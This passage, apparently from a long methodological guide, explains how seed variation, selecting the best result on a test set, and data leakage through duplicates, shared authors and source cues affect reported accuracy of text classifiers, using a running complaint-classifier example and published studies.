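| Model and training | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimated true standard deviation (points) | Real share of the variance (per cent) |
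|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 network, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 | 86 |
| BERT-base on MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 | 7 |
| BERT-large on MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 | 86 |

BERT-base behaves like the fully trained image network, and a single run represents its training setup well. BERT-large, which Jordan trained for the usual three epochs, behaves like the image network stopped after four. This fits Mosbach and colleagues' finding that failed BERT-large runs had not learned the task. Relying on a single run is therefore justified only if training works every time, which one run cannot show.

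Variation between seeds also depends on where the test items come from. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. The true standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 points on ImageNet's own validation images, but between 0.18 and 0.26 on three collections of a different kind, including one of sketches. With a standard deviation of 0.26, the best and worst of 50 runs would differ by more than a point on average. Jordan could not explain the larger variation. The experiment used images, but if text classifiers behave the same way, complaint classifiers that perform almost equally well on this company's messages may still differ on another company's.

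### What extra runs add to one test set

Even if all seeds produce equally good classifiers, averaging several runs removes some noise from the score. The law of total variance shows how much. It splits the variance of a single score into the part that comes from the draw of the texts and the part that comes from the seed. For the complaint classifier, in squared percentage points:

total variance (2.82) = variance from the texts (1.32) + variance from the seed (1.50)

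The total is the square of the binomial standard error of 1.7 points, and the seed's part is err/(2n). Averaging K runs divides only the seed's part by K:

standard error = √( 1.32 + 1.50/K )

| Runs averaged | Standard error (points) | Test texts that would give one run the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68 | 200 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 310 |
| 5 | 1.27 | 348 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 384 |
| Unlimited | 1.15 | 427 |

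Unlimited training runs would reduce the standard error about as much as labelling 227 more test messages. The standard error never falls below 1.15 points because, as Eve and colleagues noted of retraining on a fixed split, every run is tested on the same 200 messages.

Additional runs help far more when the classifiers' true accuracy varies from seed to seed. If the true standard deviation between classifiers is 2 points, a single score estimates the recipe's average accuracy with a standard error of 2.6 points. Averaging five scores reduces the standard error to 1.6 points.

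### Tuning the seed

Bethard draws nearly the opposite lesson from variation between seeds, arguing that researchers should tune the seed as they would the learning rate. They would train with several seeds, keep the run with the best validation score, and test that one. Bethard also considers it safe to combine the answers from runs with different seeds by vote, or to report how sensitive a model is to its seed.

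Bethard considers it risky to use one fixed seed throughout, because this does not guarantee that others can repeat the result, and an untuned seed will understate what the architecture can achieve. Bethard also objects to training two models with many seeds each and comparing the two sets of scores, as Reimers and Gurevych did.

To see how common these habits were, Bethard searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP papers, in June 2021 for articles that contained both "random seed" and "neural network". Of the 85 relevant articles, 48 used seeds in a risky way, with 24 relying on one fixed seed and 24 comparing models by varying only the seed. The other 37 used seeds for tuning, voting or sensitivity analysis, in almost equal numbers. The sample leaves out papers that never mention a seed. Bethard suspects that many of those used a single fixed seed, so the real share of papers that did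 so is probably higher.

Tuning the seed can help only if a good validation score predicts good performance on new texts. For BERT-base on MRPC, the top 15 per cent of Jordan's runs by validation score were on average only 0.09 points better than the rest on the test set. Suppose the complaint group trains with ten seeds and scores each run on 100 validation messages, and that the true standard deviation between classifiers is 0.2 points. The highest-scoring run will typically be 2.7 points above the average on those messages, but its real advantage will be less than 0.1 points.

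If the true standard deviation were 2 points, the same procedure would gain about 2.3 points. Jordan accepts choosing among seeds for BERT-large for this reason. Much of the gain with BERT-large presumably comes from discarding failed runs, which the group could instead prevent by training for longer.

Nor is there much reason to expect a good seed to stay good on the next task. Bui and colleagues looked for a seed that was consistently better across tasks and models, including the popular 42, and found none. (Dodge and colleagues did find one set of initial weights that ranked near the top on all four of their tasks, but with BERT-large, where seeds matter most.)

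Bethard's objection to comparing models by seeds alone is more convincing. A researcher who wants to know which architecture can produce the best model learns little from many runs with untuned seeds. One who wants to compare architectures over all their possible settings samples only a narrow part of the range by varying the seed, because the learning rate and everything else stay fixed. Bouthillier and colleagues found that luck in tuning matters about as much as the initial weights, which supports this objection. But many readers only want to know which of two published recipes will work better if they copy it, settings included. Varying the seed is a reasonable way to answer that, provided both recipes were tuned with equal care.

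### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the group trains an old and a new recipe n times each and compares the average scores. If σ is the standard deviation between runs, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √(2σ²/n). For a test at the 5 per cent level to detect a real difference Δ with 80 per cent power, Δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times that standard error. Solving for n gives

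n = 2(z_α + z_β)² σ² / Δ²

where z_α = 1.96 and z_β = 0.84. With σ = 1.2 points, detecting a difference of 1 point takes 2 × 2.8² × 1.2² ≈ 22.6, so 23 runs of each recipe. A difference of 2 points takes 6 runs and one of half a point takes 91. A t-test, which has to estimate σ from the same runs, needs one or two more.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns that researchers often put the wrong standard deviation into this formula. It has to be the spread between independent runs, not the fluctuation of the score during one run or the sampling error of the test set. In Verma's experiments with language models, σ was about 5 points, so detecting a 2-point gain would take about 99 runs per arm. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) does the same calculation for AI agents. With a typical σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9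 runs per agent, or 15 for 95 per cent power.

Running that many seeds is often infeasible for large models. After seeing a standard deviation of 4.4 points over three seeds, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, with 90 per cent power would take about 11 runs per arm, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They did not have the resources for either. Their three runs had already overturned five conclusions they had written down.

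Enlarging the test set can take fewer resources than adding runs. When seeds differ only through noise, σ shrinks as the test set grows. With 800 test messages instead of 200, the complaint classifier's σ falls from 1.2 to 0.6 points, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 6 runs instead of 23.

More texts are also preferable because the 23 runs can show that the new recipe is better on these 200 messages, but not that it is better on the company's messages in general. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, prove that runs scored on a shared test set estimate the difference between models on that test set. If the set happens to favour one model, more runs will not reduce the bias, and the spread between runs will not reveal it.

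Suppose both recipes have an error rate of about 6 per cent, and a run of one disagrees with a run of the other on 10 per cent of messages. The variance of the difference per message is then about 0.10. Chance in training accounts for 0.03 from each recipe, which leaves 0.04 for variation between messages. Even with unlimited runs, the lead on these 200 messages has a standard error of √(0.04/200) ≈ 1.4 points as an estimate of the lead on new messages. A 1-point lead that many runs have firmly established on these messages could therefore still reverse on another 200. Detecting a 1-point lead in the population with 80 per cent power would take about 3,100 test messages, however often the group retrained.

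*The MultiBERTs* (2021) proposes a bootstrap that accounts for uncertainty from both seeds and test data by resampling each model's runs together with the test texts. Knopov and Shvai simulated a similar method for a ranking score. When seeds caused most of the variation, intervals from resampling only the test items contained the true difference about 53 per cent of the time, regardless of the number of runs. Resampling both runs and test items raised this to 84 per cent with two runs per model and to 94 or 95 per cent with five to eight.

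### What three or five runs can show

Many papers report three or five runs. The table shows what a given number of runs can establish about the complaint classifier if the observed standard deviation is 1.2 points. The margin is for the average score over all seeds on the same 200 messages. The detectable lead comes from the formula above, so it is slightly too low when there are few runs. The last column gives the highest failure rate that is plausible, at 90 per cent confidence, when no run has failed.

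| Runs | 95 per cent interval for the true σ (points) | Margin of the average (points) | Detectable lead (points) | Highest plausible failure rate (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 to 7.5 | ± 3.0 | 2.7 | 54 |
| 5 | 0.7 to 3.4 | ± 1.5 | 2.1 | 37 |
| 10 | 0.8 to 2.2 | ± 0.9 | 1.5 | 21 |
| 23 | 0.9 to 1.7 | ± 0.5 | 1.0 | 10 |

Three or five runs will usually expose a badly unstable recipe but will often miss rarer failures. If 40 per cent of runs fail, as with Gong and colleagues' argument pairs, three runs will include at least one failure 78 per cent of the time and five runs 92 per cent. A recipe that fails one time in ten will complete five runs without a failure 59 per cent of the time. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) calculates that it takes 22 runs without a failure to show, at 90 per cent confidence, that a recipe fails at most one time in ten. If the real failure rate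 is 5 per cent, some runs will probably fail, so a group has to plan for 128 runs to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the rate is at most one in ten.

A few runs are also a poor basis for deciding how many more are needed. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, studied this in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. A pilot of five runs underestimates the standard deviation, σ, by 6 per cent on average, and an underestimate of 40 per cent is not unusual. In one of their examples, an error of that size leads the researcher to plan 7 runs when 17 are needed. They recommend at least 20 runs for the pilot, which is more than most text classification studies use for the whole experiment.

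Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), although both sets used the same algorithm and differed only in their seeds. When there is no real difference, a test at the 5 per cent level should give a false positive like this one time in twenty. With five runs, they found that false positives were slightly more frequent than that for Welch's t-test, which allows the two models to have different variances, and about twice as frequent for a bootstrap over the runs.

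The opposite mistake is to conclude from a few runs that two models are equally good because the difference between them is not significant. Knopov and Shvai treat this as a separate problem, in which the researcher first sets a margin below which a difference would not matter, then tests whether the true difference lies within it. The number of runs per model is

n = 2(1.645 + 1.28)² σ² / margin²

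for 80 per cent power when the two models are in fact identical. With σ = 1.2 points and a margin of 1 point, the complaint group would need about 25 runs of each. Knopov and Shvai do not trust the formula below five runs. They applied it to an earlier comparison of two ways of training an image model, with two runs each and a margin of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison had only about a 3 per cent chance of showing that the methods were equivalent. It would have taken 12 runs of each to raise that to 80 per cent, but because they had to estimate σ from so few runs, the plausible range for that number ran from 4 to 3,542.

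## Choosing the best result on the test set

So far, the complaint group has tested only one classifier, which scored 94 per cent. A group with no validation set often tests several versions on its test set. For example, it trains a network and gets 90 per cent on the 200 test messages. Then it strips out the email signatures, trains for ten more epochs, swaps the LSTM for BERT, tries another seed and moves the threshold, the predicted probability above which the classifier labels a message a complaint. It scores every version on the same 200 messages and reports the best result. Because the group has used the test messages to choose a version, the reported score is no longer an unbiased estimate, even though no version trained on those messages.

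Seldin compares choosing the best result on the test set to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. The more poor archers take part, the more likely one of them is to hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen.

### The expected best of several scores

Suppose the group has trained ten equally good classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 91 per cent. One score on 200 messages has a standard error of √(0.91 × 0.09 / 200) ≈ 2.0 points. The best of the ten scores is at most x only if all ten are. If the classifiers make their mistakes independently, the probability of that is

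P( best score ≤ x ) = F(x)ᵏ

where k is the number of classifiers and F(x) is the probability that a single score is at most x. When the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the average of the best one is

expected best score = p + M × SE

where M is the average of the largest of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws M is 1.54, so the expected best score is 91 + 1.54 × 2.02 ≈ 94.1 per cent. The group would report about 6 mistakes per 100 messages, but the company would get 9.

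In practice, the mistakes are not independent, because all ten classifiers face the same 200 messages, and only luck that differs between them can produce a winner. If two equally good classifiers disagree on a share d of the messages, the difference between their scores has variance d/n. Each classifier contributes half of that, so the best score is too high by

M × √( d / 2n )

For calibrated reruns of one two-class recipe, d equals the error rate, so the expression under the root becomes err/(2n), as in the comparison of seeds. At an error rate of 9 per cent, the square root is 1.5 points, and the best of ten reruns scores 2.3 points too high on average.

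| Classifiers tried | M | Expected best score, independent mistakes (per cent) | Expected best score, reruns of one recipe (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 92.1 | 91.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 93.4 | 92.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 94.1 | 93.3 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 95.1 | 94.1 |

The normal approximation makes the figures for 30 classifiers slightly too high. Versions of one network saved at successive epochs usually differ less than reruns do. If they disagree on only 2 per cent of messages, the best of ten accuracies will be about 1.1 points too high. The best F1 score is inflated more than the best accuracy because F1 depends heavily on the 40 complaints. The bootstrap interval of 0.77 to 0.93 corresponds to a standard error of about 0.04, so the best of ten F1 scores with independent errors would be about 0.06 too high.

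These figures assume the worst case, in which all candidates are equally good. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, equal to that of the chance variation between reruns, the best of ten scores would be about 3.3 points above the average. Half of that lead would reflect a real difference in accuracy. Choosing the highest scorer is sensible, but its score tends to overstate its accuracy on new messages.

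### Tuning on the test set in practice

In *A Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) Model for Business Sentiment Analysis* (2021), Razin, Mridha and colleagues trained an LSTM on 70 per cent of 25,000 Amazon product reviews and tested it on the other 30 per cent. They describe no separate validation set. According to the text, test accuracy was 89.5 per cent after 10 epochs, 90.9 per cent after 20 (30 in the table) and 91.33 per cent after 50 (91.93 in the table). They stopped at 50 epochs because the gap between training and test results grew after that, so the test reviews helped to determine how long the model was trained.

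This probably did little harm, because the test set had 7,500 reviews. Taking the best of three equally good stopping points would add at most about 0.3 points, half the difference between the two versions of the final figure. With a test set of 200 texts, doing the same could add up to 1.7 points.

Well-resourced laboratories do this too. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) says that RoBERTa's developers kept the version with the highest accuracy on GLUE's validation texts and reported that accuracy. One reason is that GLUE's organisers withhold the labels of the official test sets.

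Fregonara and colleagues measured how much such tuning inflates the score. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models, including BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, on three GLUE tasks. For each model and task, they made 30 random splits into training, validation and test texts, with validation and test sets of about equal size. On each split, they trained 30 versions of the model with random settings and seeds. They then compared the best test score with the test score of the version that did best on the validation set.

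| Task | Test texts | Average inflation (points) | Lowest and highest among the eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 509 | 1.8 | 1.26 and 2.81 |
| MRPC | 750 | 1.3 | 0.99 and 1.58 |
| CoLA | 1,763 | 0.6 | 0.20 and 0.85 |

This is about half of what the formula gives for 30 equally good reruns. Some random settings are clearly worse than others, so fewer versions have a real chance of scoring highest, and models that start from the same pretrained weights make many of the same mistakes. If the inflation shrinks with the square root of the test size, the same search on 200 texts would inflate the best score by roughly 2 to 3 points on these tasks.

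In a parallel experiment with images, Fregonara and colleagues scored the chosen networks on a separately collected set. The networks tuned on the test set averaged 86.12 per cent and those tuned on validation images averaged 86.16, so the advantage of tuning on the test set had disappeared.

Tuning every model on the test set hardly changed the ranking. The best model stayed the same on every task, and only two pairs of adjacent models swapped places, with scores too close to tell apart. But when one model was tuned on the test set and its rivals on validation texts, it overtook at least one rival in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and task. Researchers who tune their own model on the test set and copy their competitors' scores from elsewhere may be making this unfair comparison.

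Fregonara and colleagues call the inflation mild because it was usually smaller than the standard deviation between runs. That is fair for rankings, but less reassuring for a claim about how well a classifier works. Inflation from selection only raises scores, so it doesn't average out over many studies the way variation between runs does.

### Selecting a seed without meaning to

A researcher can search for a lucky seed without deliberately changing the seed. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, points out that each small change to a network changes the course of training. Someone who tries twenty harmless changes and keeps the best result has in effect tried twenty seeds. Peer review can add another round of selection if reviewers prefer high scores. Suppose 20 groups each test a classifier with a true accuracy of 91 per cent on their own 200 texts, and only the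 best result gets published. The published score will average close to 95 per cent, even though no group did anything wrong.

To see how much luck can affect accuracy, Picard trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 random seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01 to 90.83. Picard notes that many in computer vision would consider the gap between the worst and best seeds significant. Jordan's runs on CIFAR-10 suggest that nearly all of this spread is luck, although Picard concludes that some seeds are intrinsically better.

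The best of 10,000 seeds scored 0.8 points above the average on a test set of 10,000 images. On a test set of 200 texts, the better of two reruns typically scores that far above the average.

### Why heavily reused benchmarks held up

If choosing the best result on the test set inflates scores, the inflation should be large on benchmarks that thousands of researchers have used for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

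Recht and colleagues consider three possible reasons for a drop in accuracy: the models had adapted to the old test images, the new images came from a slightly different population, or the new sample was unlucky. Their samples of 2,000 and 10,000 images were too large for bad luck to explain so large a drop. The other two reasons can't be separated for a single model, but comparing many models helps. The later, higher-scoring models lost least, whereas they should have lost most if researchers had been fitting their models to the old images. Each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to the new images being slightly harder.

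Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues examined 120 competitions on the website Kaggle in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019). In these competitions, a random split of the test set avoids the problem of harder images. Entrants can submit repeatedly and see their score on the public part during the competition. Their score on the private part, revealed only at the end, decides the winner. The two scores generally agreed closely, and even among the best entries the gap was typically below 1 point of accuracy.

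Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had unusually large average gaps. Two of these had splits that were not properly random, and the other three had small test sets. One of those three was a sentiment classification contest on reviews, which had 3,528 submissions but only 400 public and 100 private test texts. Roelofs and colleagues do not count its gap as clear overfitting, because the gap narrowed among the very best entries. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting to the test set.

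Both studies are good evidence that reuse did not ruin large benchmarks, but a test set of 200 texts lacks most of what protected them, most clearly their size. On 10,000 examples, the best score among ten classifiers that are all 91 per cent accurate would be at most about 0.4 points too high. Recht and colleagues could not have detected inflation that small among drops of 3 to 15 points.

The ImageNet models also ranged from 21 to 83 per cent accuracy on the original images, so luck could rarely put a weak model ahead of a strong one. A small study usually compares variants that are only a point or two apart. Kaggle also scores its entrants on a private test set at the end, whereas a group without a validation set in effect reports its public score.

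The number of classes also affects how much reusing a test set can inflate scores. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, studied the worst case, in which someone uses earlier scores to design the next classifier. With two classes, k scores on n examples can be enough to build a classifier whose score is too high by an amount of the order of √(k/n). They prove that this worst-case error is smaller with more classes, such as the thousand in ImageNet.

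Someone can deliberately inflate the score in the two-class case by labelling the 200 test messages at random 101 times and learning the score of each attempt. They reverse the labels in every attempt that scored below 50 per cent, then take a majority vote of all 101 attempts on each message. The vote gets about 71 per cent of the test messages right, compared with about 59 per cent for the best single attempt. On new messages, the same procedure still gets only about half right. An honest researcher who keeps every change that raised the test score and builds on it is also combining lucky guesses, though in a milder way.

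### Keeping choice and measurement apart

The standard remedy is to split the data into training, validation and test sets. *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), a study of essay scoring with a smaller relative of BERT, sets aside 20 per cent of the data for the final test and then a quarter of the rest for tuning. For the complaint group, this would mean 600 training, 200 validation and 200 test messages. The group should also set the threshold on the validation messages. The best validation score is too high for the reasons above, but this does no harm if the group does not report it as the result. Once the settings are final, the group can retrain on all 800 messages before using the test set, so the final model can also learn from the validation messages.

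Researchers can also use a validation set for too many purposes. *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits* (van der Goot, 2021) describes how NLP researchers originally used it to compare versions of a model during development. With neural networks, they also began using it to pick the best version within each training run, and then compared more and more models on the test data, which made test sets "expire" faster. Van der Goot proposes a fourth part, a tune set, for picking within a run, so that the validation set remains fair for comparing versions. In the paper's experiments, models trained with and without a tune set did not differ significantly in performance. But with only 1,000 texts, all four parts would be small. Nested cross-validation is an alternative if the group can manage the extra training runs.

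A separate test set helps only if the group uses it once. Seldin describes a researcher who tunes a nearest-neighbour classifier properly on validation data and is disappointed by its test score. The researcher then tunes a neural network in the same way and keeps it because it did better on the test set. That choice biases the network's test score. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) extends the rule to preprocessing and suggests that an outside organisation could hold the test data. After a disappointing test, a group can continue by turning the old test set into a validation set and labelling a new test set, as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends for benchmarks that run in rounds.

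A group that has already chosen its best result on the test set and cannot label more texts can still widen the confidence interval to account for that choice. For ten candidates fixed in advance, a Bonferroni correction replaces the 95 per cent interval with a 99.5 per cent interval. For 188 correct out of 200, the Wilson interval then runs from 87.4 to 97.2 per cent instead of 89.8 to 96.5. The correction does not lower the reported score, and the corrected interval is too narrow if the group designed later candidates in response to earlier scores.

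Readers can make the same correction only if the paper gives the number of versions tried. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the best validation score they would expect for each possible number of trials. Given N trials with different validation scores, they estimate the probability that the best of k new trials is no higher than the i-th lowest score as (i/N)ᵏ. Suppose five trials scored 88, 90, 91, 92 and 94 per cent. The expected best is then 91.0 per cent for one trial, 92.1 for two and 93.3 for five. A rival model that scored 92 per cent on its only trial is 1 point above the expected score for one trial, but a paper that reported only each model's best score would show it 2 points behind.

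## Duplicates, shared authors and source cues across the split

Suppose the complaint group kept its test set untouched until the end, but 40 of the 200 test messages are copies of training messages, because some customers pressed "send" twice and others pasted a template from a consumer website. The classifier's accuracy of 94 per cent means it got 188 of the 200 messages right. If those include all 40 copies, it got 148 of the other 160 right, so its accuracy on messages that were not in the training set is 92.5 per cent.

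Copies are one form of leakage, which means information in training or testing that would not be available for new texts and that inflates the test score. If s is the share of test texts with a copy in the training set, then

test accuracy = s × accuracy on copied texts + (1 − s) × accuracy on the other texts

A larger test set from the same collection has about the same s, so it gives a narrower interval around 94 per cent, which is the wrong number. More seeds don't help either, because every run trains on the same copies. Splitting again moves the copies around but hardly changes their share. When a test message has g versions in the collection, including itself, the chance that at least one other version is in the 80 per cent used for training is about

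1 − 0.2^(g − 1)

If a random 20 per cent of the texts are held out for testing, a test text that exists in two versions has an 80 per cent chance of having its other version in the training set. With five versions, the chance that at least one of the others is in the training set rises to 99.8 per cent. The same calculation applies to authors, so when a customer wrote five messages and one is in the test set, at least one of the others will almost always be in the training set.

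*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that 35.2 per cent of the test set and 35.4 per cent of the validation set in this collection of scanned business documents had a copy or near-copy in the training set. These shares are so close that the overlap is unlikely to have come from an unlucky split.

### Repeated texts

Some datasets contain duplicate texts because they record repeated activities. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, studied 1.26 million short descriptions of purchases by two US state governments, each with a code for the type of product. Agencies often rebuy the same products, such as batteries, so after a random 80/20 split, about 61 per cent of the test descriptions in each state's dataset also appeared in training. On the Californian data, a simple word-count classifier found the right code for 56.0 per cent of the repeated descriptions and 31.9 per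 cent of the new ones. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, since products that agencies buy often may also be easier to classify.

The repeats also hid a difference between models. On one of the two datasets, a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was indistinguishable from a nearest-neighbour classifier under the random split. Under three stricter splits, DistilBERT scored 2.3 to 3.6 points higher.

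Whether to include the repeated descriptions in the score depends on what the score is meant to show. An agency that will keep buying the same batteries can expect the higher accuracy on their descriptions, but a new customer cannot. Reporting accuracy separately for repeated and new descriptions gives both readers the figure relevant to them.

Using a well-known dataset does not rule out overlap between the training and test sets. In *Memorization vs. Generalization*, Elangovan, He and Verspoor (2021) found that training texts had leaked into the test sets of several public NLP datasets.

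Exact matching finds identical texts, but it would miss two complaints that differ only in an order number. MinHash, a common method for finding near-copies, cuts each text into short overlapping pieces and computes a compact signature from them. The share of matching values in two signatures estimates the share of pieces the texts have in common. Boulila, Varone and colleagues applied MinHash to 262,276 Reddit records on four mental health topics in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (2026). After a random split, it flagged 29.1 per cent of the test records as near-copies of training records.

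### Copies made before the split

Much of the overlap in the Reddit data came from 113,081 altered versions of other posts. Adding altered versions is a common way to enlarge a dataset. Boulila and colleagues traced each one back to its original and found that 50.2 per cent of the test records were linked to a training record. Of the test records that MinHash had not flagged, 30.0 per cent were linked. They made up about 21 per cent of the whole test set, so text matching alone missed roughly two in five of all linked records.

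Oversampling adds exact copies of texts from a rare class so that the classifier trains on them more often. This is harmless if researchers copy only training texts, after the split. Agrawal and Awekar tripled the hateful tweets in a widely used dataset by Waseem and Hovy before splitting it, and reported an F1 of 94 per cent for an LSTM. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, reproduced the result from the published code, with a macro F1 of 94.5. When they split first and tripled only the hateful tweets in the training set, the macro F1 fell to 79.6.

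Arango and colleagues also calculated how much a classifier could gain by simply looking up each test tweet in the training set. With 15 per cent of the data in the test set, the chance that the three copies of a hateful tweet end up on both sides is

3 × 0.15 × 0.85² + 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 ≈ 0.38

They conclude that the lookup would find 38 per cent of the hateful test tweets, but this figure is far too low. Most of the remaining 62 per cent of tweets have all three copies in the training set, so they are not among the test tweets. If a copy is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is 1 − 0.15² ≈ 0.98. The lookup would therefore find nearly every hateful test tweet without learning anything about hate speech, and it would raise no false alarms if no other tweets repeat.

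Computing features before the split can also inflate the test score. Badjatiya and colleagues first trained an LSTM on all the labelled tweets to learn a vector for each word, so the vectors reflected the labels of the test tweets. They then trained decision trees on those vectors and tested them by cross-validation. When Arango and colleagues learned the vectors from the training tweets only, macro F1 fell from 93.1 to 73.1. Yin and Zubiaga (2021) point out in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* that another team had already failed to reproduce the original result. Counting word frequencies over the whole collection before splitting is a much less serious mistake, because the counts contain no labels.

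Such mistakes still happen. Boulila and colleagues cite Hammad and Rababah's study of mental health posts, in which macro F1 fell from about 0.96 to 0.67 once they split the original posts first and oversampled only the training part.

### Several texts by one author

Two accounts wrote 65 per cent of the hateful tweets in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, and one of them wrote more than 90 per cent of those labelled racist. Arango and colleagues estimate that a classifier would reach an F1 of 87 per cent by recognising just these two accounts and calling everything else harmless.

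They then divided the tweets so that no account was on both sides of the split. Macro F1 fell to 43.9 for Badjatiya's method and 34.9 for Agrawal and Awekar's. Part of the drop is due to class balance, because hateful tweets make up a third of the dataset but about 60 per cent or more of two of the three new test sets. But recall does not depend on the balance, and for hateful tweets it was only 15.4 and 3.5 per cent. Since almost all the racist training tweets came from one person, the experiment mainly shows that this dataset has too few authors to train a classifier to recognise other people's hate speech. It does not show how much shared authors inflate scores on more varied datasets.

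To repair the dataset, Arango and colleagues kept at most 250 tweets per account and class and added hateful tweets from a second dataset. Macro F1 on accounts absent from training rose to 78.4 and 75.8. But the second dataset supplied 1,430 of the 2,920 hateful tweets and none of the harmless ones, so a classifier could score higher by recognising which dataset a tweet came from. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a new form of leakage.

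A dataset that depends on so few people is also fragile. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) reports an attempt to download Waseem and Hovy's tweets that recovered about 10,000 of the original 16,000, of which only six were racist. Yin and Zubiaga recommend limiting each user's share of the data during collection. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) describes a collection in which only 7 of 9,534 accounts contributed more than two tweets.

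### Source marks in the ISOT fake-news corpus

A classifier can also exploit traces of where a text came from. The ISOT corpus contains 21,417 real articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Papers routinely report scores above 98 per cent on it. Yuvraj Verma investigated what those scores depend on in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026).

Each article has a subject field. The real articles have two subjects, "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and the fake ones have six others. A classifier given only this field reached an F1 of 1.000.

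The name "Reuters" in the articles themselves is nearly as strong a cue. It appears in 99.2 per cent of the real articles, usually in the opening line, and in 0.04 per cent of the fake ones. A rule that calls an article real whenever it contains the name would therefore be right 99.6 per cent of the time. The corpus also contains 6,251 duplicate articles. After a random split that ignored them, 19.4 per cent of the test articles appeared word for word in the training set.

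Verma removed these cues one at a time and retrained a logistic regression on word counts:

| What the classifier received | F1 for fake articles |
|---|---|
| Subject field only | 1.0000 |
| Title and body, nothing removed | 0.9935 |
| Title and body, without the agency's name | 0.9886 |
| Title and body, without duplicates | 0.9865 |
| Title and body, without either | 0.9814 |

With the subject field already excluded, removing the duplicates and the agency's name lowered F1 by only 1.2 points, to 0.98. The gap to a perfect score nearly tripled, but the result is still implausibly high for judging whether news is true without checking any facts.

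The remaining cue is writing style. A classifier trained on 543 articles reached 0.933, and one trained on the full set after Verma deleted the 1,000 most informative words still reached 0.926. The strongest signs of a real article included "said" and the names of weekdays, which news agencies use to attribute and date their reports. The strongest signs of a fake one included "video", "featured" and "getty", the name of a photo agency, which come from how websites present pictures.

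### The same classifiers on other topics

Verma then trained on some subjects and tested on others. The training set had the agency's political news as real articles and three of the fake subjects. The test set had the agency's world news and the other three fake subjects. In a separate experiment, Verma trained on earlier articles and tested on later ones. The table compares the best linear model with a fine-tuned DistilBERT. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake article gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real one.

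| Test articles | Linear model, F1 | Linear model, AUC | DistilBERT, F1 | DistilBERT, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.991 | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 1.0000 |
| Later articles | 0.977 | 0.9993 | 0.992 | 1.0000 |
| Other subjects | 0.807 | 0.9872 | 0.259 | 0.9654 |

The change in class balance explains about three quarters of the fall to 0.807. Only 12 per cent of the test articles on other subjects were fake, compared with 46 per cent in the random split, and this alone lowers precision. When Verma resampled the real articles to restore the original balance, the linear model's F1 was 0.943.

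Verma puts the genuine loss at 5.2 points of average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks fake articles above real ones. That figure is probably too high, because average precision also depends on the share of fake articles in the test set. A random ranking would score about 0.46 on the first test set and 0.12 on the other. AUC, which does not depend on that share, fell by 1.2 points. The model misranked about one pair of fake and real articles in 78, instead of one in 2,000.

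DistilBERT did better than the linear model on the random split but far worse on other subjects, where it labelled about 77 per cent of the real articles fake. Its test F1 on those subjects averaged 0.26 over five seeds, compared with an average of 0.9999 on validation articles from the training subjects. A better threshold would have raised the test F1 to about 0.80, but choosing one requires labelled articles on the new subjects.

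Verma concludes that the larger model exploited the agency's style more than the linear model did. But style alone can hardly explain the result, because the world news came from the same agency. DistilBERT probably also learned which topics went with which label. It also received the punctuation and digits that Verma had removed for the linear model, so the two models differed in available cues as well as in size.

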